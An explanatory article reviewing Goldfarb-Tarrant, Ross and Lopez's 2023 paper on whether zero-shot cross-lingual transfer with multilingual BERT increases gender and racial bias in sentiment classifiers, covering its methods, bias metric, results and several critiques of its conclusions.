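# "Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis" (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023)

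## The question and the background it needs

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), a paper in natural language processing, compares two ways of building a program that scores how positive or negative a text is. The first uses text and examples in the language where people will use the program. The second uses text in many languages and examples in English. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez found that programs built the second way often treat demographic groups less equally. By their reading, bias rose in five of the nine comparisons and stayed roughly level in the other four.

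Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Björn Ross and Adam Lopez wrote the paper at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics. They posted a preprint in May 2023 and presented the final version that December at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) in Singapore. The final version also lists Goldfarb-Tarrant under Cohere, a company that develops large language models. According to a CV on Goldfarb-Tarrant's website, the job there was head of safety and began in May 2023, after an internship at Amazon in 2021–22 on multilingual transfer for sentiment analysis.

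### Two routes to a classifier

Sentiment analysis automatically scores how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it to track what customers write about a product. In this study the scores run from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), like the star ratings on shopping sites. Developers normally build a sentiment classifier by supervised learning, in which they give a model many texts with the correct scores, or labels, and adjust it until its predictions come close to them. Star-rated reviews already have labels, but large labelled collections exist in only a handful of languages, and paying people to label texts in a new one is expensive.

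Transfer learning reduces the number of labels needed by splitting training into two stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on a large body of unlabelled text, typically by hiding some words and having the model predict them. BERT, the family of language models in this study, learns this way. In fine-tuning, developers add a new final layer that outputs one of the five scores, then continue training the whole model on labelled reviews. A modest number of these reviews can be enough because the model has already learned a lot about the language.

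A firm that wants a classifier for Japanese reviews can take a BERT model pre-trained on Japanese text, fine-tune it on Japanese reviews with star ratings, and apply it to new Japanese reviews. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call this monolingual transfer, and the finished classifier is a monolingual system.

The firm can also start from multilingual BERT, a single model pre-trained on text in many languages, including Japanese and English. It fine-tunes this model on English reviews only and then applies it to Japanese ones. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, "zero-shot" because it uses no labelled Japanese examples. The assumption is that the model can combine what it learnt about Japanese in pre-training with what it learnt about sentiment from English reviews. This can work because joint pre-training tends to give texts with similar meanings similar internal representations,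 whatever their language. What the model learns about the English word "annoying" then carries over, at least in part, to its Japanese counterpart.

Cross-lingual transfer is attractive mostly because it saves money. The firm doesn't have to pay for Japanese labels, and English ones are plentiful. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez fine-tuned their zero-shot system on more than two million English reviews, over ten times as many as they used for each monolingual system. The same fine-tuned model can also be used for every language in its pre-training data, so a firm that expands to Germany and Spain doesn't need to train another. Monolingual transfer is impossible for a language without labelled reviews, but all five languages in the study (Japanese, German, Spanish, Chinese and English) have them, because the comparison required a monolingual system for each.

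Developers sometimes compromise by adding a small number of labelled examples in the target language, which is called few-shot transfer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez excluded it because they reasoned that any link between multilingual training and bias is easier to see without target-language labels.

### What counts as bias

A classifier is biased, in the paper's sense, if its scores differ systematically across many pairs of sentences that are identical except for the demographic group they mention. For example, a sentence that calls a conversation with a boy irritating should get the same score when "boy" is replaced with "girl". A Japanese sentence about an annoying conversation with "that person" should likewise get the same score as one about "that Korean person". Different scores on a single pair would be weak evidence of bias.

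This definition concerns equal treatment, not accuracy. A classifier that wrongly gives both conversations five stars is unbiased by this definition. The definition suits only some tasks. In hate speech detection, the group a sentence mentions can properly affect the answer, so the paper's test sentences cover only cases where it should not.

Such bias can cause two kinds of harm, which the scholar Kate Crawford distinguished in a 2017 lecture. Representational harm is damage to how a group is portrayed. For example, if a newspaper uses a classifier to chart the mood of readers' comments by topic, and the classifier marks down any comment that mentions Koreans, the chart will show hostility toward Koreans even where those comments are no harsher than the rest. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. If a tutoring site ranks tutors by the sentiment of their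 written reviews, and "my Korean tutor was strict" scores lower than "my tutor was strict", the Korean tutor will drop down the list and lose bookings.

Both examples are invented, and the paper contains no real ones. Sentiment analysis is usually one component of a larger product, and the harm depends on the product. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez write that without a particular application in mind, they can measure whether bias is present but cannot estimate which harms it will cause.

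### Why bias might cross between languages

Earlier work gave some reason to expect multilingual pre-training to reduce bias. In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and two co-authors had found that sentiment classifiers with monolingual pre-training were less biased than classifiers trained only on labelled data, and they attributed this to the stabilising effect of more data. Multilingual pre-training adds still more data, but from other languages, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had two arguments for thinking that this matters.

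The first argument is that a word and its translation can differ in tone. The Japanese *gaijin* (外人) means about the same as the English "foreigner" but sounds more negative. Multilingual sentiment systems are known to make errors with such cultural meanings, with words that have several senses, and with dialect, all of which are also known sources of bias. A model that treats "foreigner" and *gaijin* as near-equivalents could carry the tone of one over to the other. This could either increase or reduce bias. A classifier tuned on English might well treat *gaijin* as less negative than it is, which would make a Japanese system less biased against foreigners. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect scores to shift, but a weaker reason to expect them to shift against the minority.

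The second argument is about grammar, and it yields a definite prediction. In languages with gender agreement, other words in the sentence change form with the gender of the noun. A tired doctor in Spanish is *el médico cansado* if he is a man and *la médica cansada* if she is a woman, so the article and the adjective both repeat what the noun has already told. English marks none of this. The reasoning then runs in three steps:

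1. Earlier studies had found that gender agreement increases the amount of gender information in a model's internal representations of words.
2. A 2022 study that Goldfarb-Tarrant co-wrote had found that the amount of gender information in those representations correlates with gender bias in what the model does.
3. Multilingual pre-training mixes languages that have agreement with languages that lack it. A language without agreement should therefore end up with more gender information than it would have had alone, and a language with agreement should end up with less.

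Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez therefore expected multilingual training to increase gender bias in Japanese, Chinese and English, which have little or no gender agreement, and to decrease it in German and Spanish. Their argument rests on grammar alone, so the prediction did not depend on attitudes to women in the countries concerned. They report that the prediction held in all five languages.

They had no comparable theory for race. The groups that count as minorities differ by country. The Japanese test sentences, for example, mention Koreans and Okinawans, and the German ones mention Turks and Roma. Prejudice this specific to a country seemed unlikely to transfer through text in other languages, so they expected the zero-shot systems to show no more racial bias than the monolingual ones.

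### Earlier work and the later thesis

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez write in their introduction that they were aware of no earlier work on how cross-lingual transfer affects bias. As worded, this claim is wrong. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) had already studied gender bias in cross-lingual transfer, though with a different task.

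Their task was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. They collected biographies from the web in Spanish, German and French and took the English ones from an existing dataset. In their main experiments they removed names and gendered words such as pronouns. For each occupation they took the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy on women and its accuracy on men, then averaged these differences over occupations. A gap of zero would mean that the classifier was equally accurate for both. To study transfer, they trained a classifier in one language and then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the data in another (or all of it for German, where they had fewer biographies), so their transfer was not zero-shot.

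With multilingual BERT, the gap was larger after transfer from English in all three target languages. For Spanish, it was 4.16 percentage points when the classifier was trained only on Spanish biographies, and 5.48 when it was trained on English ones first. The gap rose from 4.89 to 7.51 for German, but only from 8.75 to 8.97 for French. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues left some occupations out of the transfer experiments, but it suggests that transfer can increase bias, as the 2023 paper found.

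They also tried an older technique, in which each word has one fixed vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and researchers align the vectors of different languages in a shared space. The gap for Spanish shrank from 6.56 points without transfer to 2.83 or 3.49 with it, depending on the direction of the alignment. But accuracy fell from 64% to 42% or 34%. The smaller gap is weak evidence of fairness when the classifier gets most people's jobs wrong.

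One result from the 2020 study goes against the prediction about grammar. The study measured how unevenly the vectors for occupations lie between words for men and words for women. In English this score fell from 0.083 to 0.064 after alignment to Spanish, and in Spanish it rose from 0.080 to 0.089 after alignment to English. Aligning English to a language with gender agreement thus made it less biased by this measure, whereas the 2023 argument predicts more bias. This does not refute the prediction, because distances between word vectors are not sentiment scores, and aligning finished vectors differs from pre-training one model on mixed text. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite the 2020 study only as evidence that grammatical gender strongly affects bias inside such vector spaces. They mention neither the direction of that effect nor the experiments on transfer, and their prediction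 had less support in earlier work than their account suggests.

The paper's conclusion makes a narrower claim, that this is the first study of how cross-lingual transfer affects social bias in sentiment analysis, and this is much easier to defend. The nearest earlier work is *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022), which tested multilingual and single-language models for bias when scoring the emotion in tweets. Each model was trained on labels in the language it was tested in, so no labels crossed from one language to another. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (Levy, John and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from the same month, May 2023, compared multilingual with monolingual training for sentiment analysis, but always with some labels in the target language. Several groups were evidently studying how multilingual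 training affects bias at the same time, but nobody else seems to have tested how biased a sentiment classifier is in other languages when all its labels are in English.

Goldfarb-Tarrant returned to the question in a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), supervised by Lopez and Ross. Goldfarb-Tarrant argues there that researchers tend to test for bias at a single stage of a system and so miss how it enters at one point and spreads to another. The thesis therefore traces bias from pre-training to the finished classifier, and from one language to the next. Goldfarb-Tarrant concludes that monolingual transfer generally improves fairness, while multilingual transfer often makes fairness problems worse and calls for care. In the published sentiment studies, however, monolingual transfer was compared with classifiers that had no pre-training,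 and multilingual transfer was compared with monolingual transfer. Neither comparison shows whether a zero-shot system is fairer than a classifier without pre-training, which may be a developer's only alternative.

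## How to build the test and measure the bias

### Three systems for each language

A zero-shot system differs from a monolingual one in both its pre-training text and its labels, so if it is more biased, either could be the cause. To separate these two possible causes, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built a third, intermediate system for each language, which starts from multilingual BERT but learns sentiment from reviews in the target language. Developers rarely build such a system, because anyone with Japanese labels, for example, can use a Japanese BERT.

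| System | Label in the paper | Pre-training text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | mono-T | Target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Intermediate | mono-XLT | Many languages | The same 200,000 |
| Zero-shot | ZS-XLT | Many languages | About 2.2 million in English |

If the intermediate Japanese system is more biased than the monolingual one, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute the increase to multilingual pre-training. If the zero-shot system is more biased than the intermediate one, they attribute that increase to the English labels.

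Neither step changes only one thing. Multilingual BERT is also a larger model, and they fine-tuned it with a higher learning rate. Moving from the intermediate to the zero-shot system changes the language of the labels, but it also multiplies their number by more than ten. English offers a partial check on this, because there both sets of labels are in English and only their amount and source differ. (For the same reason, the English "zero-shot" system isn't really zero-shot.)

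The zero-shot results for the five languages are also not fully independent, because they all come from the same fine-tuned model. A quirk of that model could show up in every language.

### The reviews and the released models

The target-language labels come from the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus, a collection of customer reviews from 2015 to 2019. For each language, it has 200,000 reviews for training and two sets of 5,000 for evaluation. The reviews are spread evenly across the five star ratings.

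The zero-shot system learns from a much larger set of American reviews, plus the English part of the multilingual corpus. In the American data, 73% of reviews had either one star or five. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues discarded reviews with the more common ratings until all five ratings were equally frequent, which left about two million reviews. Otherwise the zero-shot system might have given more extreme scores just because its training data had more extreme reviews.

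Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez measured the classifiers' performance on reviews using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. The monolingual systems scored between 0.56 (Chinese) and 0.65 (English) on reviews in their own language. The zero-shot system scored 0.69, but on American reviews, so this figure doesn't show how well it works in Japanese or German. The bias test doesn't fill that gap, because it doesn't measure accuracy.

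The reviews are no longer available from their original sources. Amazon has deprecated the multilingual corpus and stopped hosting it. The data providers have withdrawn the American reviews too, according to a *Defunct dataset* notice on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Without a saved copy, nobody can retrain the systems exactly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues announced that they were releasing their code and models, which would at least let others rerun the tests, but it is unclear whether the models are still online.

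The abstract gives the number of released models as 1,525, but the paper's own figures add up to 1,425. Most of these are checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training. An appendix multiplies three types of model by five languages, five training runs and 15 checkpoints and gets 1,225 instead of 1,125. The other 300 are zero-shot models. The corrected total still counts each zero-shot model five times, once per language, and includes a distilled (smaller) Spanish model that didn't exist. Removing the duplicates and the distilled Spanish model leaves 1,110 distinct models. The mistake doesn't affect the results, which come only from the fully trained models.

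### The test sentences

The test uses artificial sentences rather than Amazon reviews, because real reviews that mention women differ from those that mention men in many ways besides gender. The English sentences come from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), which introduced 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. A typical template is "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", where the person can be a first name or a phrase such as "my sister". Four templates have no emotion word, as in "I saw [person] in the market".

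The test uses 40 emotion words, ten each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Half describe feelings ("angry") and half describe situations ("annoying"). They make the sentences range from very positive to very negative, so the test can detect a classifier that treats men and women alike in happy sentences but not in angry ones.

*Bias Beyond English* extended the test to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. The researchers worked with a native speaker of each language and often changed sentences to make them sound natural. For example, Chinese doesn't use "himself" as English does, so "found himself in an annoying situation" became a sentence about experiencing an annoying event. German and Spanish needed rules for grammatical gender. The researchers reviewed 200 examples per language by hand, corrected the templates, and repeated the process.

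The gender test compares ordinary words for women and men, such as "she" and "he", in all five languages. What the paper calls race differs from language to language and includes nationality, religion and immigrant background:

| Language | Groups in the race test | Gender pairs | Race pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Chinese, Korean, Okinawan and "foreign" people | 3,340 | 2,004 |
| German | 16 groups, including Turks, Poles, Roma, Sinti, Jews, Muslims, Syrians and Vietnamese | 3,200 | 5,236 |
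| Spanish | People with first names typical of immigrants | 4,240 | 6,360 |
| English | People with typically African American first names | 2,880 | 5,760 |
| Chinese | No race test | 4,928 | – |

The team did not build a race test for Chinese because they lacked the kinds of sources, such as government reports and sociological studies, that they used to identify groups facing prejudice for the other languages.

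The pair counts come from *Bias Beyond English*, but they may be double the true numbers. The two English counts add up to exactly 8,640, the number of sentences in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's whole set. This suggests that the table gives the number of sentences, and each pair contains two.

The team used these sentences to compare classifiers with and without pre-training. Those without it were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, trained here only on which words a review contained, not their order. They were more biased than the monolingual BERT systems for both gender and race in every language, though the gender bias was often against men. But the two groups differed in the type of classifier as well as in pre-training. The older classifiers were also much worse at the task, with an F1 of 0.38 in Japanese against 0.62 for BERT, so some of their bias could come from crude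 and erratic predictions.

The monolingual systems in the two papers have the same F1 scores and number of training steps in every language. They are apparently the same models, so the later paper added the multilingual systems to existing results.

### From pairs of scores to one number

The main measure is the average difference between the two scores in a pair:

bias = (1/N) Σ [R(s_i | A = a) − R(s_i | A = b)]

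Here N is the number of pairs, and s_i is the sentence in pair i. A is the demographic group the sentence mentions, which is either a, the privileged group (men, or the racial majority), or b, the minoritised group (women, or a racial minority). R is the classifier's score, from 1 to 5. Σ adds up the differences for all pairs. If a sentence gets a 4 with "he" and a 1 with "she", its difference is 3. A positive result means bias against the minoritised group, and a negative result means bias against the privileged group. The result can range from −4 to 4.

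Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and consider three classifiers:

- The first gives the minoritised group one point less in 12 pairs and treats the other 88 equally. Its bias is 12 × 1 / 100 = 0.12.
- The second treats 97 pairs equally, but in the other three the score falls from 5 to 1. Its bias is 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12.
- The third gives the minoritised group two points less in ten pairs and two points more in another ten. Its bias is (10 × 2 − 10 × 2) / 100 = 0.

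The first two classifiers have the same bias by this measure, but they could do very different harm. A tutor may hardly notice if reviews occasionally lose one star, but could lose bookings if a classifier scores a rave review as a terrible one. This measure shows no bias in the third classifier, even though changing the group mentioned changes the score in a fifth of the pairs.

A contingency table shows these differences. It has a row for each score the privileged group can get and a column for each score the minoritised group can get, and each cell counts the pairs with that combination. For the second classifier it might look like this, if the sentences about the privileged group get each score 20 times:

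| Privileged group's score | Minoritised: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **5** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Pairs with equal scores lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The minoritised group has the lower score in pairs below the diagonal, and the privileged group has the lower score in pairs above it. The three pairs in the bottom left corner are those whose score falls from 5 to 1. The first classifier would have 12 pairs just below the diagonal. The third would have 10 pairs two steps below it and 10 two steps above.

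This was useful in *Bias Beyond English*, where the table for the older German classifiers showed that they often switched from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a minority. The German BERT system more often switched from neutral to negative. It also made some errors in the minority's favour, which lowered its average.

The published tables are grids of coloured squares without numbers, and the colour scale differs between models. A reader can see which kinds of error a system makes, but can't compare how often two systems make them.

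### How large is 0.12?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shade the area within 0.12 of zero in their graphs, which is 3% of the four-point range between the lowest and highest scores. They took the 3% figure from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who tested 219 systems from a competition on emotion in tweets. They report that the earlier study found a system's average bias to be at most 3% of the range.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured bias slightly differently. They averaged the pairs that favoured women separately from the pairs that favoured men, and these separate averages stayed within 3% for the systems with a statistically significant bias. The formula above would give the same systems a lower figure, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. For race, even the separate averages were at most 1.2%. A band of 3% is therefore generous, especially for race.

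The band also doesn't mark a safe level. *Bias Beyond English* calls it "an arbitrary choice" and warns that smaller values may still be unacceptable. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote that the practical effect of such small biases needed further study. The band is best used as a visual aid for comparing graphs.

### What can mislead

In the later thesis, Goldfarb-Tarrant writes that many studies of bias contradict one another because they measure it in slightly different ways. Several choices in this test could cause such contradictions.

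The wording of the templates can change the measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 rewordings of seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's English templates, keeping the meaning roughly the same. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" became "She is feeling angry due to the situation". They then tested one sentiment classifier for gender bias on each version. The result changed in 13 of the 40 cases. A significant bias in favour of men disappeared in nine, one appeared in three, and the bias reversed in one. For "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", three of the six rewordings made the bias insignificant.

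Averaging over many templates, as *Cross-lingual Transfer* does, makes the result less dependent on any one of them. All three systems are tested on the same sentences, so an odd template affects them all, but not necessarily equally. A small difference between two systems could therefore disappear with other wording. *Bias Beyond English* acknowledged this problem and recommended testing several paraphrases of each template, but *Cross-lingual Transfer* used only the original templates.

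The German and Japanese race tests have a different problem. A German sentence about a conversation with *dem Türken* ("the Turk") is paired with one about a conversation with *ihm* ("him"). If the first sentence scores lower, the classifier may associate Turks with something bad. But people may also mention nationality more often in negative contexts, in which case "the Swede" could lower the score just as much. In the paper's Japanese example, "that person" becomes "Korean person". The English translation keeps the word "that", but the Japanese sentence drops it, so a reader could take the Japanese sentence to be about Koreans in general.

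The team left the majority unnamed because expressions such as "white people" are uncommon and occur only in particular settings, so a sentence containing one is not a neutral comparison either. This is a fair objection to naming the majority, but it doesn't rule out a control group. If "the Turk" scored lower than "him" and "the Swede" did not, prejudice would be a much better explanation than the mention of a nationality.

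Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, distinguish measures that compare groups with each other from measures that compare each group with a common background, such as the original sentence, and argue that the right choice depends on the question. The German and Japanese tests show whether mentioning a minority changes the score, but not whether the classifier treats that minority worse than other groups that could be named. Czarnowska and colleagues also point out that an average over groups does not show how much each one contributes. The German figure combines 16 groups, so a large penalty for Roma and none for Vietnamese people could produce the same average as a moderate penalty for both.

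The English and Spanish race tests avoid the problem of unnamed majorities because both sentences contain a first name. But a name also suggests a person's age and social class. The Spanish names come from research on the prestige and stigma of first names, and the team acknowledges that the list partly mixes up immigrant status with class.

The last difficulty is randomness in training. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting values of the new final layer, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues noticed in early experiments that bias varied substantially between training runs. Performance on reviews stayed stable, so a developer who checked only performance would miss this variation. The researchers therefore trained each system five times and used the most common of the five scores for each sentence. If the five versions give a sentence 4, 4, 3, 4 and 2, its score is 4.

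Voting makes the result steadier but hides how much the five versions disagreed. The graphs show 95% confidence intervals, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues computed over the sentence pairs. These indicate how much the average might change with other sentences of the same kind, but not how much it might change if someone trained five new versions and let those vote. Even for sentences, the intervals may be too narrow, since thousands of pairs share a few templates and emotion words and are far from independent. If two systems' intervals don't overlap, the difference could still be an accident of training. Reporting each version's bias separately would have shown how likely that is.

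## What changed, and where the bias came from

### Nine comparisons

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the monolingual and zero-shot systems on five gender tests and four race tests. They published the averages only as a graph, so this table is based on their written description of that graph.

| Test | Language | Zero-shot system compared with the monolingual one |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Japanese | More biased |
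| Gender | English | More biased |
| Gender | Chinese | More biased |
| Gender | German | Slightly lower average, much wider confidence interval |
| Gender | Spanish | Slightly lower average, much wider confidence interval |
| Race | German | More biased |
| Race | Spanish | More biased |
| Race | Japanese | About the same |
| Race | English | About the same |

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez write in the abstract that systems with cross-lingual transfer "usually become more biased". "Usually" here means five cases out of nine, and one of the five, Chinese, is doubtful. They describe the two Chinese averages as similar in size but opposite in sign. If the average moved from −0.05 to 0.05, for example, the classifier would favour the other gender but would be no further from equal treatment. If Chinese is not counted as an increase, bias rose in four of the nine cases.

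They also write that zero-shot systems have "equal or greater bias" than monolingual ones, although the German and Spanish averages for gender fell slightly. They count these two results as unchanged because the intervals are wider. With the same number of pairs, a wider interval means that the differences within pairs vary more. The German zero-shot system therefore probably changed its score more often, or by more, when "him" became "her", but the changes favouring women and men largely cancelled out. "Equal or greater" fairly describes how unevenly the systems treated individual pairs, though it doesn't fit these two averages.

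Gender bias sometimes ran against women and sometimes against men, but the average racial bias never ran against the privileged group in any language or system. Racial bias was also larger. The scale of its graph reaches 0.6, while the scale for gender runs only from −0.25 to 0.15. In German and Japanese, some of this could come from leaving the majority unnamed, but the average didn't run against the privileged group in the English and Spanish name tests either.

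### Behind the averages

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues discuss three sets of contingency tables, for gender in Japanese and Chinese and for race in German.

The Japanese monolingual system had almost no gender bias, and its few errors were spread evenly. Both multilingual systems were clearly biased against men. In the intermediate system, most errors were changes between neutral and either positive or negative. The zero-shot system was less biased on average than the intermediate one, but it gave the top score too readily to sentences about women.

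In Japanese, cross-lingual transfer worsened bias against men rather than women. *Bias Beyond English* suggests why this happens in sentiment analysis. A program that guesses people's occupations may link men with prestigious jobs, but a sentiment classifier can also link them with violence and aggression.

On the Chinese gender test, the monolingual system's errors were mostly one point. The intermediate system's errors were similar but slightly more scattered. The zero-shot system often jumped between the highest and lowest scores. The jumps went in both directions, so its average bias was no larger than the monolingual system's. This is the study's clearest case of a large change that doesn't show up in the average. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still judge the monolingual system to be better.

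In the German race test, the intermediate system often gave a sentence the top score of 5 when it mentioned nobody's origin and the bottom score of 1 when it mentioned a minority. This produced by far the largest jump in bias in the study, and the researchers could not find out why. The zero-shot system made this error less often, and its table looks more like the monolingual system's. But many of its errors were still drops from 5 to 1, and it was more biased overall than the monolingual system.

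None of these tables shows which score was correct. If a German sentence calls a conversation irritating, a 1 for the version about a Turk is reasonable and the 5 for the version about "him" is the mistake. If the sentence calls the conversation wonderful, the 5 is reasonable and the 1 is the mistake. The classifier treats the two people unequally in both cases, but the likely causes differ. The researchers could have used the emotion word in most sentences to tell these cases apart.

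### How the predictions fared

The prediction about grammar was that gender bias would rise in Japanese, Chinese and English and fall in German and Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count the German and Spanish results as "unchanged" when they compare the systems overall, but as reductions when they check the prediction. If these small drops are real, the prediction held up well, and zero-shot transfer slightly reduced average bias in two of the nine tests. At most three languages support the prediction if the drops are noise.

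Chinese also provides only weak support for the prediction, which was about multilingual pre-training. The relevant comparison is therefore between the monolingual and intermediate systems. In Chinese these two behaved alike, and the big change came only with the English labels. Mixing grammars in pre-training does not explain that change. Gender bias clearly rose at the predicted stage only in Japanese and English.

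Even five clear matches with the prediction would be weak evidence for it. If each average were equally likely to rise or fall whatever the grammar, all five would match one time in 32. That calculation assumes the languages are independent, but all five zero-shot results come from the same fine-tuned model. If three averages were bound to rise and two to fall for reasons unrelated to grammar, the two falls would be in German and Spanish by chance one time in ten.

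Besides having gender agreement, German and Spanish are both European languages written in the Latin alphabet, unlike Japanese and Chinese. English is therefore the only language in the study that can separate the effect of grammar from the effect of script, and it is an unusual case because it is the language of the zero-shot system's labels. A better test would include several more languages of each kind, such as Finnish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet and have no grammatical gender. It would also measure how much gender information each model holds, which the whole argument depends on but the study did not measure.

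For race, the researchers had expected zero-shot systems to be no more biased than monolingual ones, but in German and Spanish the zero-shot systems were more biased. They suggest that racial bias may transfer when languages share the same prejudices. English text probably contains little about Okinawans, so it would hardly affect a Japanese classifier's bias against them. But Arabs face prejudice in many Western countries, so text in other Western languages could add to a German classifier's bias against them.

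This is plausible for German, but they did not test it. Splitting the German result by group would be a simple check. If they are right, bias should have risen more for Arabs and Muslims than for Sorbs, a small Slavic minority in eastern Germany that few foreign texts mention. The explanation fits Spanish less well, because the Spanish increase came with the English reviews and not with the multilingual pre-training. For the explanation to hold there, American reviewers would have to express attitudes to immigrants' names in product reviews.

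### Pre-training or English labels?

The researchers used the intermediate system to split each change in bias into two parts. If the average bias were 0.02 in a monolingual system, 0.10 in the intermediate one and 0.12 in the zero-shot one, they would attribute 0.08 of the increase to multilingual pre-training and 0.02 to the English labels.

Pre-training made the larger difference for gender in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, and for race in German. The English labels made the larger difference for gender in Chinese and for race in Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the increase in bias is "largely, but not entirely" due to pre-training.

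That conclusion is less secure than the list suggests. Two of the five cases listed under pre-training are gender bias in German and Spanish, which did not increase. Of the five increases in the first table, three came mainly with pre-training and two with the English labels. One of those three is the unexplained jump in German.

The two steps also sometimes changed bias in opposite directions. For Japanese gender and German race, bias rose with multilingual pre-training, then fell when English labels replaced the target-language ones. The most biased of the three systems in these tests was therefore the one that combined multilingual pre-training with target-language labels. A German firm that paid for German labels to train multilingual BERT would have ended up with more racial bias than one that used only English labels.

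To explain why multilingual pre-training would increase bias, the researchers point out that its text contains a great deal of discriminatory content, probably much more than product reviews do. But the monolingual models also learnt from large amounts of general text, so this doesn't explain why the multilingual ones were worse. The researchers leave open whether prejudice passes from one language to another or multilingual training increases bias in some other way. For instance, a model of limited size tends to represent each language less well when it has to cover many, a problem called the curse of multilinguality. Elsewhere they write that the results demonstrate transfer of bias between languages, but the experiment can't show this because both explanations predict the same result.

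### What else differed between the systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that they kept the models and training procedures as similar as they could. An appendix lists the remaining differences:

| | Monolingual system | Multilingual systems |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 179 million |
| Vocabulary | 30,000–32,000 entries | 120,000 entries |
| Learning rate | As in Amazon's earlier experiments | 100 times higher |

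The difference in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, is less serious than it looks because it comes from the larger vocabulary. BERT stores a list of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry, so about 90,000 extra entries add roughly 69 million parameters. The rest of the network is about the same size.

The vocabulary could still contribute to the bias. Its entries are words and pieces of words, and the model splits any word that has no entry. Many languages share the 120,000 entries, so a German word is more likely to be split than it would be with a vocabulary made for German alone. If the names of minorities are split more often than common words such as "him", the multilingual model may represent those names less well. The researchers mention this as a possible cause of the German result, since German has many long words and endings.

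The learning rate is harder to rule out as a cause. It controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a high rate can overwrite more of what a model learnt in pre-training. Amazon had used a rate of 0.0000008 in its experiments with multilingual BERT on the review corpus. The lower rate evidently works for that model, so the researchers could have used it for all three systems. Because they raised it for both multilingual systems, any effect of the higher rate would look like an effect of multilingual pre-training. Retraining the intermediate systems at the lower rate would show whether the higher rate had an effect.

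Accuracy is a separate problem with the English labels. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the intermediate systems, and gives one for the zero-shot system only on American reviews. The experiments at Amazon give an idea of the missing figures. They compared multilingual BERT fine-tuned on 200,000 reviews in the target language with the same model fine-tuned on 200,000 English reviews. One task was to predict the exact star rating, and the other was to predict only whether a review was positive or negative.

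| Language of the test reviews | Exact rating correct: target-language labels | Exact rating correct: English labels | Positive and negative confused: target-language labels | Positive and negative confused: English labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 62.0% | 48.1% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Spanish | 58.9% | 48.0% | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| Japanese | 57.2% | 39.0% | 8.0% | 19.4% |
| Chinese | 55.1% | 39.7% | 10.8% | 27.6% |

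Guessing would get 20% of the exact ratings right. The zero-shot system in the bias study learnt from over ten times as many English reviews, but the extra data probably didn't close the gap. When Amazon increased the English data from 100,000 to 200,000 reviews, average accuracy in the other languages rose only from 43.9% to 44.0%.

The Chinese zero-shot system confuses positive and negative in over a quarter of reviews. Its predictions for many Chinese sentences are therefore uncertain, and a small change of wording can move a score from one extreme to the other. Scores jumped in this way when a sentence mentioned a woman instead of a man. These jumps may have more to do with the system's low accuracy in Chinese than with learned stereotypes about women. If so, users would still get unequal scores, but the remedy would be to improve the classifier's accuracy rather than to reduce stereotyping.

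Low accuracy can't explain all of the increases in bias. Random mistakes should favour each group about equally, so they widen the interval without moving the average much. They are a poor explanation for the Spanish result on race, where the average rose and the loss of accuracy was the smallest of the four. They also don't explain the increases that came with pre-training, because the intermediate systems learnt from target-language labels and were probably about as accurate as the monolingual ones.

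### A similar study with a different answer

Levy and colleagues, in a study at the same conference, also asked whether multilingual training changes bias in sentiment analysis. They tested Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish, and also separated pre-training from fine-tuning. They found that multilingual fine-tuning usually increased bias and multilingual pre-training had no consistent effect, which is nearly the opposite of what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found.

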